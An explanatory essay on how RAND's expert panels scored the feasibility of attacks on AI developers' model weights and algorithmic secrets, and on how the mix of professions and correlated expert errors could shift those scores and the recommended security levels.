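# Choosing the experts who judge how AI developers could be attacked

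## What the experts are asked, and who they are

Companies that develop advanced AI hold secrets that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want. Estimates of how easily an attacker could take those secrets rest largely on expert judgment. Researchers recruit a panel, ask its members how feasible various attacks would be, combine the replies into scores and use the scores to recommend protective measures. Some panel members break into computer systems for a living, some protect them, and some have recruited spies. Anyone who relies on the scores needs to know what the researchers asked and what each kind of expert is in a position to know.

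Most of this work concerns model weights, the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, so they hold the result of all the computing, data and research that went into it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves.

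Theft also removes the developer's control. A company that offers a model through a website can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that people who hold a model's weights can run it on their own computers, which makes it harder for anyone to monitor what they do with it. NTIA was discussing weights that developers publish on purpose, but the same is true of stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, compares weights with a second kind of secret, the techniques and design know-how behind a model. A thief who has the weights can run the model at once, while one who has a training technique first needs the computers, data and engineers to use it. The thief can then apply that technique to one model after another.

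There is little direct evidence about such thefts. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. More recent public evidence is mostly about distillation, in which a developer copies the abilities of somebody else's model by training its own on that model's answers, without obtaining the weights. The developer Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned of large-scale distillation campaigns by six China-based firms, according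 to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is one of dozens of methods, and these campaigns are not evidence of how often a bribe or a break-in would work.

Skilled intruders also tend to stay hidden. Most of the persistent, well-equipped groups that security specialists track, including state agencies, operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never learned of the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about. A count of detected attacks would therefore understate what the strongest attackers can do.

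When measurements are missing, researchers use expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting judgments from selected experts. One common form is the Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. RAND's 2024 procedure was somewhat similar. Its experts gave first estimates, later saw tentative scores and proposed changes, and finally discussed the scores with one another in workshops.

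### The rating task

RAND's team first needed a list of attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to the protected asset, such as a bribe, a software flaw or a break-in. The interviewers asked open questions about which routes of attack AI developers should address, which they underrate, and which have public examples. They added a vector to the list if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if a majority of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that real cases existed without public evidence. The experts influenced the list of attacks as well as the scores.

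The result was 38 vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials such as passwords, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The remaining four are access to data or networks by unusual means, such as wiretaps; physical access to equipment, from a doctored USB stick left in a car park to a military takeover; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence (HUMINT), which means obtaining secrets through people by recruitment, bribery, extortion or planted employees.

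RAND sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. OC stands for operational capacity.

| Attacker class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional acting on an opportunity | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
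| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Besides money and staff, the definition covers state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications, which OC4 and OC5 attackers can draw on. RAND also put insiders in OC3, because a disgruntled researcher has far less money than a crime syndicate but already has access to sensitive resources. According to RAND, the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of operations reach OC5.

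For each pairing of vector and attacker class, the experts estimated feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, 4 means 60 to 80 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent.

RAND gave its experts a definition of success so that they would all estimate the same thing. An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if several more steps remain. Breaking into a company laptop counts if it brings the attacker nearer to the weights, but not if it is a random laptop with no useful permissions.

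The experts assume that the victim is an average technology company with only the security mechanisms that are available everywhere. If an attack vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assume that the victim also has that defence. The scores are therefore not forecasts for any specific AI developer, which may have a much larger security team than the average firm.

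The experts must estimate whether the victim has the weakness, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead despite the cost and risk. Even an expert who knows the technology thoroughly has to guess how much risk a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would accept. RAND also asked what is feasible today, and judged each class of attacker by its most capable member.

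The score applies to a single operation. If ten attackers each try independently with a 10 per cent chance of success, which is well within a score of 1, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. The danger can therefore be considerable even when the score is low, if many attackers are interested.

### From a score to a security requirement

Candidate placement, one of the HUMINT vectors, shows how the numbers work. An attacker recruits and trains someone before that person applies for a job, and helps them become a strong candidate for a sensitive post. The training need not be specific to one employer, since many organisations look for similar people, so a state that does this regularly can draw on agents whom it prepared long before it chose the target. This is the row in RAND's table:

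| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

From left to right, the row shows that an amateur, a lone professional and a crime syndicate each have at most a 20 per cent chance of success by this method. A state agency has a 40 to 60 per cent chance in a standard operation, and more than 80 per cent if the operation is among that state's top priorities.

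RAND then used the scores to recommend protective measures, grouped into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. RAND's basic rule places a measure against a given vector in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. Candidate placement first scores above 1 at OC4, so measures against it belong in SL4. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 across the five classes, so measures against it belong in SL3. RAND's team also considered how measures work together and the need for several layers of defence, and it revised the levels in further consultation with the experts.

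Under this rule, only the step from 1 to 2 decides where a measure goes. The OC3 score for bribery could drop from 4 to 2 and the measures would stay in SL3, but whether experts put a syndicate's chance of placing a candidate at 15 or 25 per cent would change the level of the measures against it. In nine of the 38 rows of RAND's published table, the first three classes all score 1 and a stronger class scores higher. In ten others, the OC3 score is exactly 2 and both weaker classes score 1. For these nineteen vectors, half of the list, a one-point change in the OC3 score would be enough to move the measures into or out of SL3.

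SL3 requires a programme against insider threats and continuous testing by hired attackers. SL4 adds isolated storage for the weights and hardware that limits how fast data can leave it. At SL5, the top level, armed guards protect the site at all times, nobody may work on the system alone, and the security team maintains eight independent layers of defence. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out plans for SL5 facilities in which trained models would run.

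### The people who give the scores

RAND's 2024 interviewees came from government, the security industry and AI companies, and a few were insider-threat specialists. Experts in this and later similar studies have six backgrounds worth distinguishing.

Offensive operators break into systems for a living, either for a state or as hired testers. A company that hires a tester names a target inside its own network, and the tester tries to reach it and then explains how. Operators see attacks from the attacker's side, including failed attempts and successes the victim never noticed. Those who work for a state know tools and methods they may not be free to describe.

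Defenders protect an organisation's systems. They include engineers who install updates and investigate alarms, and security chiefs who decide what to spend money on. They know the weaknesses of their own systems and the attacks that set off an alarm or left a trace. Some guard government networks and know things that few others could. One expert RAND consulted reported that classified networks, which are supposed to have no connection to the internet, showed unintended communication about 300 times a year.

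Intelligence officers specialize in people. An officer who runs human sources looks for someone with access, learns what that person wants or fears, and builds a relationship, often under a false identity. In describing this method, RAND stresses that the employee need not know whom they are helping. For example, someone who thinks AI progress is too fast could be told that they are helping to slow it down. Officers know how such approaches went in their own service, and counterintelligence officers, who hunt foreign spies, know about the ones they caught, but secrecy rules cover most of this knowledge.

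Insider-threat specialists study or investigate harm done by people with legitimate access. They work from personnel files, access records, interviews and court cases, and many advise organisations on how to notice trouble early. A typical case is that of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from within the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Specialists can learn a great deal about motive and method from such a case, but only after it has been discovered.

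A vendor is a firm that sells security products, testing or threat reports. On a panel, the word means somebody who works for one. Vendors have many customers, so they may recognise a method that each victim has met only once. They see only the organisations that hire them and the kinds of attack that their products or investigators detect. Vendors sometimes also help to run these studies. Dan Lahav, who wrote the 2024 RAND report with five others, is chief executive of the security firm Irregular, according to the firm's page about the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

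The last group is the AI developers' own employees, both security staff and researchers. They know where the weights are, how many people can access them, and which rules colleagues ignore when a deadline is close. They also have records that nobody outside the company can inspect. For example, the figure of 24,000 fraudulent accounts comes from Anthropic, and an outsider could hardly have counted them. However, these employees directly see only their own company's experience.

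These backgrounds overlap, since one person may have hacked for a government, then worked for a vendor, and now run security at an AI developer. Panel composition means the share of a panel that comes from each professional background, and RAND's table came from a panel with one particular composition. Would a different panel have given different scores, and would enough of them have risen from 1 to 2 to change what a developer is advised to do?

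## Why the mix of professions could change a score

A panel would score an attack differently if its members had learned about attacks from different evidence, and people in different professions usually have. Nobody sees every attack, and which ones each profession sees depends on how news of them reaches people in that job.

### What each profession sees

Defenders mainly know about attacks that somebody detected. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a sense of how much they miss. It covers intrusions investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies call in after a break-in. The victim's own organisation noticed the intrusion first in 52 per cent of cases. An outsider told the victim in 34 per cent, and the attacker did in the remaining 14 per cent, as attackers often do when they want a ransom. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed.

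Spies are harder to detect than thieves who want money. The median intrusion in Mandiant's cases went undiscovered for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden entrance that attackers install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that such equipment cannot run the usual security software and stores little data, so investigators find few traces. Companies commonly keep activity logs for 90 days, so the record of how such an intruder got in is gone by the time they discover the intrusion.

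Defenders don't notice every attack, which can distort their estimates of how often attacks succeed as well as their counts of attacks. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on a group of companies and 45 succeed. If the defenders notice 50 of the 55 failures but only 10 of the 45 successes, they see a success rate of 10 in 60, or 17 per cent, which scores 1 on RAND's scale. The true rate of 45 per cent scores 3. These numbers are invented, but defenders will underestimate the success rate whenever successful attacks are harder to notice than failed ones. They are therefore likely to give scores that are too low to methods that are hard to detect.

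Offensive operators know what worked against the targets they were given. Hired testers attack with the client's permission and do not go to prison if caught. RAND's score includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead despite the risk, so testers may overrate methods that are technically easy but dangerous for a real criminal. They also have little experience of bribing or blackmailing staff, because clients do not normally allow it.

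Operators who have worked for a state know about tools that other experts doubt. According to RAND, even some senior security experts are unfamiliar with certain offensive tools or presume them infeasible, especially the tools of well-funded states. One source of this error is judging an attack by its price. An expert might reason that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code on somebody's computer through the Chrome browser, and conclude that few attackers would bother. But a state agency that already owns such a tool can reuse it many times at far lower cost. An expert who knows these tools only from market prices may not realize this, unlike someone who has worked inside such an agency.

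Intelligence officers see secret state operations that defenders don't. They also know how often their own service's approaches failed, so they have some basis for estimating a success rate. They will probably score recruitment, bribery and planted employees higher than defenders do, at least for state attackers. Their mistakes are likely to come from applying their experience too widely. An officer from a rich service may assume that a crime syndicate has the same training, money and false identities, or that a software engineer would respond to an approach as a foreign official did. The rest of the panel will find such mistakes hard to correct because the experience behind them is secret.

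Insider-threat specialists see insiders who were caught. Their files leave out employees who stole without ever coming under suspicion, which makes insider theft look rarer and clumsier than it is. The files also include few employees who had the same access and grievances as the thieves but stole nothing, so resentment looks like a stronger warning sign than it is. It is hard to say which error is larger, so the direction of a specialist's bias is less predictable than a defender's.

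Vendors see attacks on their customers' networks. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw (32 per cent), followed by deceptive phone calls (11 per cent), while deceptive emails accounted for 6 per cent. These percentages cover only the organisations that Mandiant investigated. They may miss an employee who photographs a screen for money, because this leaves no malicious software behind and the employer may never have a reason to call an investigator. A vendor's employee might also have worried more about spies in 2025 than in 2024, because espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 per cent of the attacker groups that Mandiant observed.

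A security vendor with many customers sees more cases of rare attack methods than a single company does. Mandiant, for example, has investigated cases of North Korean IT workers taking remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and the median case went undiscovered for 122 days. An investigator who has handled several of these cases has reason to rate candidate placement higher than a defender whose own company has never found a planted employee.

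Employees of AI developers know one company in detail, but RAND asks about an average one. An employee who answers from experience is therefore rating the wrong company, and the scores will be too low if that company is better protected than average.

### Shared training and shared cases

The professions may still give much the same answers, because their members have read the same reports and often attended the same kinds of course. Experts in many fields agree closely. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations between experts from earlier studies, which range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. A correlation of 1 means that two people's estimates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In a study of thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast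 advertising pages, the average was 0.60. Good experts agree partly because they are all close to the truth, but in the paper's worked examples, accuracy alone required a correlation of no more than 0.5.

Broomell and Budescu explain agreement between experts with a model in which each expert weights pieces of information, called cues, adds them up and makes some random errors. When they varied the parts of this model, the correlation between the cues usually affected agreement much more than the weights did. Two experts who look at closely related facts will therefore tend to agree even if they disagree about which facts are important. In a small test, 16 fantasy baseball players estimated the worth of real players from statistics alone. Agreement was highest, at 0.88, in the group whose statistics were most closely related, and lowest, at 0.61, in the group whose statistics were least related.

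If security experts rely on the same published break-ins, the same model predicts that a defender and an intelligence officer will give similar scores, even if their jobs have taught them to emphasise different things. Experts from different professions do have a lot in common. RAND says that the Cybersecurity Framework, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, had influenced many of its interviewees. The experts' careers also overlap, and RAND's rounds of feedback and workshops gave them further common ground.

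Experts share few known cases of the attacks that states keep secret, however, and RAND's experts disagreed most about attacks of this sort. Their opinions varied relatively little on ordinary hacking but widely on attacks through people, physical access, suppliers and unusual routes such as wiretaps. They disagreed especially about the use of side channels (reading secrets from a machine's emissions or other unintended signals) and about direct access to large numbers of software flaws that nobody else has found. They also agreed much more about the three weaker attacker classes than about the two strongest, OC4 and OC5.

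This is the pattern to expect if public cases produce agreement and private experience produces disagreement. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND reports the spread of opinion by type of attack and not by profession, and experts who were only guessing about secret operations would also have disagreed. The pattern does suggest that the mix of professions should matter most in the scores for state attackers and for methods outside ordinary hacking.

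### How a few seats move an average

RAND calls its scores a rough, rounded average of the opinions it received. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the team could not calculate an exact mean and looked for a "center of mass". A plain average is simpler than RAND's method, but it shows how much the number of seats given to each profession can affect a score.

Take candidate placement by a crime syndicate, which RAND scored at 1. Suppose that the defenders on a panel put the chance of success at 10 per cent and the intelligence officers put it at 50 per cent. If s is the officers' share of the seats, then:

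panel average = 10% + 40% × s

The average reaches 20 per cent, the top of the band for a score of 1, when the officers hold a quarter of the seats, or five seats on a panel of 20.

| Officers on a panel of 20 | Panel average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 1 |
| 6 | 22% | 2 |
| 10 | 30% | 2 |
| 15 | 40% | 2 |
| 16 | 42% | 3 |
| 20 | 50% | 3 |

The sixth officer moves the score from 1 to 2. Under RAND's rule, measures against planted applicants would then move down from SL4 to SL3, so more companies would need them. A company that only aims to keep out crime syndicates would now be advised to guard against planted applicants, although nobody on the panel has changed their mind and there is no new evidence.

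Chance alone could produce such a change. Suppose a quarter of all suitable experts think like the officers, and researchers draw 20 people at random without regard to profession. About 38 per cent of such panels would contain six or more who do, and would give a score of 2. The others would give a score of 1.

The tipping point depends on how far apart the groups' estimates are. If the officers' estimate were 90 per cent, three officers on a panel of 20 would be enough. If it were 30 per cent, they would need more than half the seats. If both groups said 10 per cent, the average would be 10 per cent whatever the mix of professions.

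Disagreement between the groups does not always change the level. If the defenders said 5 per cent and the officers 15, every possible mix would give a score of 1. If they said 30 and 70 per cent, the mix would change the score, but the score would always be above 1, so the measure would stay in the same level. The mix changes the level only when the groups' averages lie on opposite sides of 20 per cent, and then even a small difference can be enough. If the defenders said 18 per cent and the officers 22, a panel with a majority of officers would give a score of 2 instead of 1.

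This limits how many of RAND's recommendations a different panel could change. For the nineteen vectors where a one-point change in the OC3 score could move measures into or out of SL3, a different mix of professions could change the recommendations only if the professions' scores fell on opposite sides of the threshold. Such a split is less likely for OC3 than for OC4, because RAND's experts agreed more about OC3 than about the state attackers.

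The method of averaging matters too. If each expert gave a whole-number score, the defenders would say 1 and the officers 3, so five officers out of 20 experts would bring the average to 1.5. Whether the fifth or the sixth officer raised the final score would depend on how the researchers rounded halves. If they took the median, the middle answer, a minority of officers would have no effect, but with eleven officers the median would be 50 per cent and the score would jump from 1 to 3.

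### Counting independent judges

The mix of professions can shift the average score, and it also affects how much confidence a large panel deserves. Averaging works because people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. A mistake that everybody makes remains, however many people the researchers ask.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of sources with related errors is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of experts has the same correlation r between their errors, the calculation is short. If v is the variance of one expert's error (the average squared error, when errors average out to zero), the average of n independent experts has a variance of v/n. For experts with correlated errors, the variance of the average is v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. Setting this equal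 to the variance of a panel of independent experts gives the size of that panel:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The effective number of experts is n when r = 0 and one when r = 1, because everybody then makes the same mistake. For values of r in between, it rises towards a limit of 1/r as the panel grows. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* describes the loss from correlated errors as constant, since adding experts reduces only the part of the error that is personal to each of them. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same 1/r limit for experts who state probabilities, as RAND's experts in effect did.

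Suppose that judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a profession and are uncorrelated across professions. Twenty people from one profession then count as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 3 independent judges, and a thousand would count as only about 3.3. Twenty people split evenly between two professions count as about 5.4 independent judges, and twenty split evenly among five professions count as about 10.5.

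If a single expert is typically 20 percentage points off, the average of 20 independent experts would be about 4.5 points off. The average would be about 12 points off if all 20 came from one profession, and about 6 points off if four came from each of five professions. RAND's scoring bands are 20 points wide, so a 12-point error could easily put an attack in the wrong band.

These inputs are illustrative. The 0.3 is not a measured correlation between defenders, and the assumption that different professions make unrelated errors is almost certainly too generous. Broomell and Budescu conclude that uncorrelated experts are very rare. The correlations they list can't be used directly in the formula, because they are between opinions and r is between errors, but they give little reason to expect zero. The next table shows the effective number of judges on a panel of 20 if errors are also correlated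 across professions, with the correlation inside each profession kept at 0.3.

| Correlation between professions | One profession of 20 | Two professions of 10 | Five professions of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Even a modest correlation between professions removes much of the benefit of mixing them. At a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of judges on the five-profession panel falls by almost half. At 0.3, judges are as likely to share mistakes with someone from another profession as with a colleague from their own, so the mix of professions makes no difference.

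Researchers have measured this with AI models that grade other systems' answers, where the correct answers are known. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine such models had an average error correlation of 0.39 and counted as 2.2 independent judges. The first five supplied 90 per cent of the benefit, and the results for smaller panels closely followed the formula. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 AI judges from several model families, which together counted as about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so judges from different families still had many mistakes in common. Adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another version of one already on the panel. Security professions may be more or less alike than families of AI models. If the ratio between the two correlations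 were similar, the row for 0.2 would be the closest to reality.

All of this assumes that the added experts know something about the question. An average gives equal weight to an intelligence officer who says 50 per cent after years of placing agents and a software engineer who says 50 per cent because they have no idea. Adding six people of either kind would move the score for candidate placement from 1 to 2, but only the officers' answers would be a reason for a company to change its defences.

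Broomell and Budescu discuss a formula by the decision researcher Hogarth that takes knowledge into account. It gives the correlation between the panel's average and the truth:

accuracy of the average = (average accuracy of one expert) × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Accuracy here means correlation with the truth, and r is the average correlation between the experts' estimates. Under the formula, adding an expert who differs from the rest can improve the panel's accuracy more than adding a better one who thinks as they do. But differences that come from ignorance lower accuracy. Suppose ten experts' estimates each have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and 0.3 with one another. Their average has a correlation of 0.82 with the truth. If ten people who guess at random join them, the average correlation between panel members falls from 0.3 to 0.07, so the panel looks far more diverse, but the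 accuracy of its average drops to 0.73. If the ten newcomers instead knew as much as the first ten, and the two groups agreed only because both were partly right, the accuracy would rise to 0.90.

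## Two RAND studies of attacks on AI developers

RAND has published two studies in which a panel of experts judged how attackers could steal from an AI developer. The 2024 study covers model weights. The second, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, came out in July 2026 and covers algorithmic secrets, the know-how behind a model. Both teams described their experts and how they combined the answers, so readers can check how much the mix of professions could have influenced the results.

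### The experts on model weights

Each AI company's security team forms its own view of who might attack and how. RAND argued that one team's idiosyncratic view could affect people far outside its company, and that companies and policymakers needed a shared basis for discussion. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts to build that basis. In the table, frontier AI companies are those that develop the most capable models.

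| Category | Experts | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior security staff of frontier AI companies | 8 | 25% |
| Other senior staff of frontier AI companies | 6 | 19% |
| Government national security staff specialising in information security | 6 | 19% |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 | 19% |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 | 13% |
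| Insider-threat experts | 2 | 6% |

RAND's concluding chapter mentions 31 experts, but these categories add up to 32.

Fourteen of the 32 people (44 per cent) worked for a frontier AI company at the time. Including the four who had left, 18 (56 per cent) had worked for one. Ten people (31 per cent), the six other senior staff and the four independent AI experts, have labels that do not mention security. They know who needs to use the weights and what would slow researchers down, but a research manager, for example, has no particular reason to know whether a criminal gang could tap a cable.

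RAND had no separate category for offensive operators, intelligence officers who recruit sources, or specialists in physical security or supply chains. Some of the government and industry experts had probably worked as offensive operators, but RAND sorted people mainly by employer, which doesn't show whether someone spent a career attacking networks or defending them.

RAND's 38 attack vectors are more varied than these labels. Fifteen are ordinary hacking, five are specific to AI, and the other 18 (47 per cent) involve people, physical access, suppliers or unusual routes such as wiretaps. Only the two insider-threat experts, 6 per cent of the panel, have a label that relates to any of those 18. Other members may well have known a lot about bribery or break-ins, but readers can't tell from the published categories.

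The acknowledgements thank 18 experts by name, along with others who preferred to stay anonymous. Readers can look up the careers of the 18 named experts, but they can't find out which attacks each person commented on.

### How opinions became scores

RAND's table contains 190 scores, one for each pairing of 38 attack vectors with five attacker classes. Across the rounds of estimates, feedback and in-person workshops, most experts commented on a minority of the vectors. RAND encouraged them to prioritize scores they disagreed with.

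Each score therefore reflects the judgment of fewer than 32 people. A minority of 38 vectors is at most 18, so even if 17 experts commented on 18 vectors each and the other 15 commented on all of them, the average vector would have had about 23 judges. The average would be about eight if each expert commented on ten vectors, which seems more realistic for busy senior people, and about four if each commented on five. The number also varies by vector, since more people on this panel could comment on stolen passwords than on side channels.

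Having fewer judges reduces precision less than one might expect, because experts share many of their mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 32 judges are as precise as 4.4 independent ones, and eight judges are as precise as 3.3. The bigger problem is that the people who commented on an attack may have a different mix of professions from the whole panel. Suppose the two insider-threat experts put a crime syndicate's chance of placing a candidate at 90 per cent and everybody else puts it at 10 per cent. If all 32 answered, the average would be 15 per cent, a score of 1. If only eight answered, including both specialists, it would be 30 per cent, a score of 2, and measures against planted applicants would move to a lower security level.

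Specialists have more influence over the scores for attacks they know about, which may be a good thing. It also means that insider-threat experts, who made up 6 per cent of the panel, had more influence on the human intelligence scores than their share suggests, perhaps much more. RAND did not publish how many people commented on each vector or their professions, so nobody outside the team can work out the mix of experts behind any single score.

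Asking experts to concentrate on mistaken scores also makes the results harder to interpret, because an expert's silence can mean agreement, ignorance or lack of time. Suppose five people first estimate an attack's chance of success at 10 per cent, which gives a draft score of 1. Three others object and say 50 per cent, and the remaining 24 say nothing. The average of the eight stated opinions is 25 per cent, a score of 2. If the 24 silent experts agreed with the draft, the average of all 32 opinions is about 14 per cent, a score of 1. RAND describes its scores as a rough average of the opinions it received, which suggests it counted only stated opinions, but the researchers may have allowed for silent agreement when they looked for the "center of mass".

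The RAND researchers also ignored any score an expert proposed that existing evidence directly contradicted. They give the example of an expert who calls an attack infeasible for a class of attacker although several members of that class have carried it out. This rule protects the scores from experts' ignorance of what some attackers can do.

In practice, the rule probably raises scores more often than it lowers them. A few documented successes are enough to refute an expert who says an attack cannot happen, but an expert who rates an attack too highly is much harder to refute, because a lack of known cases may only mean that the attackers stayed hidden. Strictly, a documented case does not contradict a score of 1, which allows a success rate of up to 20 per cent, so an attack that worked three times in a hundred attempts would still score 1. But RAND also describes a score of 1 as "likely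 infeasible", and a reader who reads it that way will think that three known cases disprove it.

The rule is least effective for secret state operations, which RAND's experts disagreed about most. The researchers could check opinions about ordinary hacking against a long public record. There are few public cases of secret state operations, so an expert who wrongly dismissed one would usually have kept their vote.

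Finally, the researchers had to interpret the answers that were not numbers, for example by deciding what score from 1 to 5 to give "difficult but possible for a good criminal group." Another team with the same notes might have scored some answers one step higher or lower. The researchers had even more discretion over the security levels. They tried to include all the feedback they received and looked for reasonable compromises when experts contradicted one another, but they followed no strict formula.

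### Agreement and disagreement about weights

The experts agreed far more about ordinary hacking than about other methods, and far more about weaker attackers than about the strongest states. According to RAND, most agreed that the feasibility of attacks on AI systems themselves was very uncertain. Model extraction, in which an attacker works out a model's weights from its answers to many questions, was more contentious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recall that the 2024 experts varied widely in how plausible they found it.

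A 3, the middle of the scale, might therefore come from eight experts who all put the chance of success at about 50 per cent, from four who say 10 per cent and four who say 90, or from people who have no idea and choose the middle. RAND's table shows the same number in each case. Only the second case gives a reason to ask whether the two groups come from different professions.

The experts were approaching a consensus that insiders were a significant source of risk and that companies should make a serious effort to reduce it. Yet their answers about human intelligence varied widely. The two findings are compatible, because people can agree that a dishonest employee would be dangerous and still disagree about whether a crime syndicate could recruit one. Only two of the 32 were insider-threat experts, so the general concern must have come mostly from people with other jobs.

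The experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. There was significant agreement on SL1 and SL2. On SL3, some wanted slightly more security, some slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. On SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about what protection is possible. Their views ranged from thinking that SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker to thinking that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

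The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless far fewer people had access to them, for example in the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. There was a heated debate about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights, which some experts called extremely useful and cheap and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. In general, the most controversial measures were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security infrastructure is necessary and that confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a computer is processing it, is promising.

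RAND does not break down the scores or the disagreements by profession, so its studies don't show whether these positions match the experts' professions. A research manager might oppose a cut in access because it would slow the team down, and a government security specialist might support it because agencies work that way, but the two sides could just as well have been two groups of security chiefs.

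There were good reasons not to publish a full breakdown. Averaging each of the 190 scores separately for six categories of expert would have produced 1,140 averages, most of them based on one or two people if about eight people commented on each vector. An average for the two insider-threat experts would also have come close to revealing what each of them had said. But RAND could have compared AI company employees with everybody else on whole categories of attack. If eight people commented on each of the five human intelligence vectors, the two groups would have given 40 opinions in total. Those opinions would have come from far fewer than 40 people, so the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

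### The experts on algorithmic secrets

The 2026 study had a smaller panel of 20. Two weeks before a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked the participants to study definitions and rate attacks and protective measures on worksheets. Ten people attended the two-day workshop, and the other ten took part asynchronously. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They kept all contributions anonymous and, like the 2024 team, did not publish how many people they had invited.

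| Expertise | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | 4 | 20% |
| Security leadership | 4 | 20% |
| Human intelligence attacks | 3 | 15% |
| Hardware security | 3 | 15% |
| Security product management | 2 | 10% |
| Supply chain attacks | 1 | 5% |
| Radio-frequency and over-the-air attacks | 1 | 5% |
| AI research | 1 | 5% |
| AI safety | 1 | 5% |

This table sorts people by what they know, while the 2024 categories sort them mainly by employer. It is more useful for judging whether the panel could assess a given attack, but less useful for judging participants' interests, because it does not show how many worked for AI companies, governments or vendors. Five of the 20 (25 per cent) were experts in attacks that use human intelligence, supply chains or radio signals. They may have carried out such attacks, studied them or defended against them, so the number of offensive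 operators is unknown here too.

Some participants had more than one area of expertise, but the numbers add up to 20, so the researchers seem to have counted each person once. If so, a security chief who had been an intelligence officer would appear only under security leadership.

Some of the experts may have contributed less than their place in the table suggests. The researchers tagged the notes and transcripts with codes, including one for the speaker's role. The role codes cover engineers, security leaders, hardware specialists, product managers, AI researchers and AI safety experts, but not experts in human intelligence, supply chains or radio attacks. According to a note, some areas of expertise have no code because the researchers left out people who had only filled in the worksheets. The five attack experts therefore appear not to have attended the workshop or given an interview,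 unless the researchers coded some of them under a second area of expertise. If they did neither, the researchers counted their ratings, but the rest of the panel never heard their reasons.

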